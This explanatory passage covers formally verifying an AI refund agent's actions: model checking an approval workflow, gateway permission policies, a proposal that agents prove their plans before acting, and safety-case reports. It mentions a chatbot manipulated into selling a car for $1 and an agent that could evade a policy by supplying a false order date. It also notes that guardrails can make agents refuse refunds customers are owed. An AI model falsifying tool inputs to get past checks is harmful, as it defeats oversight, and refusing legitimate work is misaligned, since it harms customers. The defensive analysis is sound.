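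Standard procedures, such as cancelling an order and refunding it, can be proved in advance like Soteria's sub-plans. The approval workflow needs a model checker because its faults depend on the order of events. Suppose the first design lets the agent change the amount of a refund request until it pays, and lets it pay once a manager has approved. The model needs only three facts: whether a manager has approved, whether the amount is still the one she approved, and whether the agent has paid. Five states are reachable, and the search finds this run:

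1. The manager approves a refund of $120.
2. The agent changes the request to $500.
3. The agent pays $500.

The shop can fix this by cancelling the approval whenever the amount changes. This leaves only three states (waiting, approved and paid), and the agent can pay only the approved amount. Because the model records whether the amounts match rather than the amounts themselves, the result covers refunds of any size. It assumes that the real software checks the approval and makes the payment in one indivisible step.

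### Checks that need the plan or live data

| Question | When the shop can answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the rules ever allow a refund of more than $100 without approval? | before release |
| Can the workflow pay an amount that no manager approved? | before release |
| Does this new plan look up the order before paying? | when the agent has written the plan |
| How much has the customer already had back on this order? | at the call |
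| Has a manager approved this amount? | at the call |
| Has the money reached the customer? | after the call |

Before release, engineers can prove that the software will check whether a manager has approved a refund, but that check has no result until a customer requests the refund. Programming languages split their checks in a similar way. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) points out that Java checks much of a program before running it, but still checks at run time whether each position in a list exists.

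A check made when the agent calls a tool is only as reliable as its data. AWS gives the example of a policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The policy takes that date from the tool call's arguments, which come from the language model. If the agent gives last week's date for an order from last year, the policy won't block the refund. AWS explains in the same post that a customer's tier, by contrast, comes from a login token that the model can't alter. The shop should therefore have its own software look up the order date.

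The gateway can also use the policies before a call, when an agent requests the list of available tools. It leaves out any tool that the policies would always deny, so the agent doesn't waste steps trying to call it.

### The case for proof before every action

Erik Meijer, a programming language designer, wants to go further than permission checks. He proposes that an agent should always write a program containing all the actions it intends to take, instead of calling one tool after another. A checker should then prove that the program obeys formal rules before any of it runs.

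Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, contrasts this with criminal law, where courts presume people innocent because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. He reverses the presumption for agents because an unsafe action can do great harm, whereas refusing a plan does little harm and the agent can write another. Like the proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI, he wants the AI to find the proof and a separate checker to verify it, so that nobody has to trust the language model.

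One of Meijer's examples is a car dealership's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell him a car for $1. In Meijer's design, the plan defines a set of possible sales, and the business rules define the set of permitted sales. A solver looks for a possible sale that is not permitted. It finds the $1 sale, so the plan never runs. For the refund agent, the sets would consist of orders and amounts.

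Checking the whole plan first can also prevent jobs from stopping halfway. If an agent cancels an order and a runtime monitor then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The earlier check can prevent this if the reason for blocking the refund is known when the check runs.

The first drawback, which Meijer acknowledges, is that the shop has to formalize its business rules before it can prove that a plan obeys them. The checker rejects false proofs, which is why Meijer calls the arrangement "watertight", but it will approve the sale of a car for $1 if an employee enters $1 as the minimum price.

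The second drawback is delay. A Cedar decision took a median of 10 microseconds in Disselkoen and colleagues' tests of the Rust engine. Writing a new plan takes longer, so the customer has to wait, and it also costs more. With Claude Opus, Soteria's airline tasks cost more than twice as much as they did without guardrails, although Meijer says that generating another plan costs nothing.

The third drawback is refused tasks, and here the comparison with criminal law is weakest. If the agent can't prove that an $80 refund is permitted, a customer may go without money that the shop owes her. With Claude Opus, the agent completed fewer Toolathlon tasks under Soteria than it did without guardrails, and CaMeLoT can reject plans that have nothing wrong with them. In 2025, Meijer wrote that nobody had formally measured how writing a plan first affects an agent's performance. Soteria's later results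 suggest that planning first helps with customer service but can hurt on long, varied tasks.

Requiring proof is therefore most justified for actions that are hard to undo and have clear rules, such as payments. The shop could let the agent look up the customer's own orders with only a permission check, require a proved plan before it makes a payment, and pass the request to an employee after, say, three rejected plans. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) describes a later talk in which Meijer develops the idea further, using type systems to keep proposed actions separate from real effects.

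### A verification report for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it pays only refunds the shop's rules allow. Claims about the tools, rules, framework, plans and workflow support this main claim, each with its own evidence. A report labelled only "formally verified" is useless here, because the reader can't tell which claim it supports. The table shows what a report on the approval workflow could contain, with made-up version numbers.

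| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | G(pay ⇒ approved ∧ amount = approved_amount), for refunds that need approval |
| Model | One refund request, which the agent can change and pay and a manager can approve |
| Bounds | Any number of steps and any amount, but only one request at a time |
| Result | True in all three reachable states |
| Trusted assumptions | The software checks the approval and pays in one step. Only the gateway can reach the payment system. Approvals come from real managers. |
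| Versions | Workflow 7, gateway settings 12, refund tool 2.3, and the version of the model checker |
| Untested parts | Two requests on the same order, failures at the payment provider, and managers who approve without reading |

The property should appear as the exact formula that the engineers checked, next to the English rule, so that a reviewer can compare them. The bounds show how far the result extends. For example, this search does not cover two requests that together exceed the price of the order, so the safety case needs other evidence about them. Each trusted assumption also needs its own evidence, such as the failed attempt to pay from the agent's machine. Torlak's theorems are a good example of stating assumptions clearly, because they include "the solver is correct" as a condition.

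Version numbers let a reader work out which evidence still applies after a change. For permission rules, Cedar's comparison of the old and new versions can help. If the two are equivalent, every earlier result about which requests the rules allow still applies. If the new rules are less permissive, proofs that the rules never allow certain refunds remain valid, but the engineers must recheck that the rules still allow the refunds customers are owed. If the new rules are more permissive, the engineers must recheck the prohibitions.

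Auditors also need records from operation. In AWS's developer guide, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service logs every decision so that security and compliance teams can review it. Such a log can show that the gateway refused a $500 refund on a particular day. Auditors still need the analysis from before release to show that the rules would refuse every refund of that kind, and the payment provider's own records to show that the provider sent the right amount.
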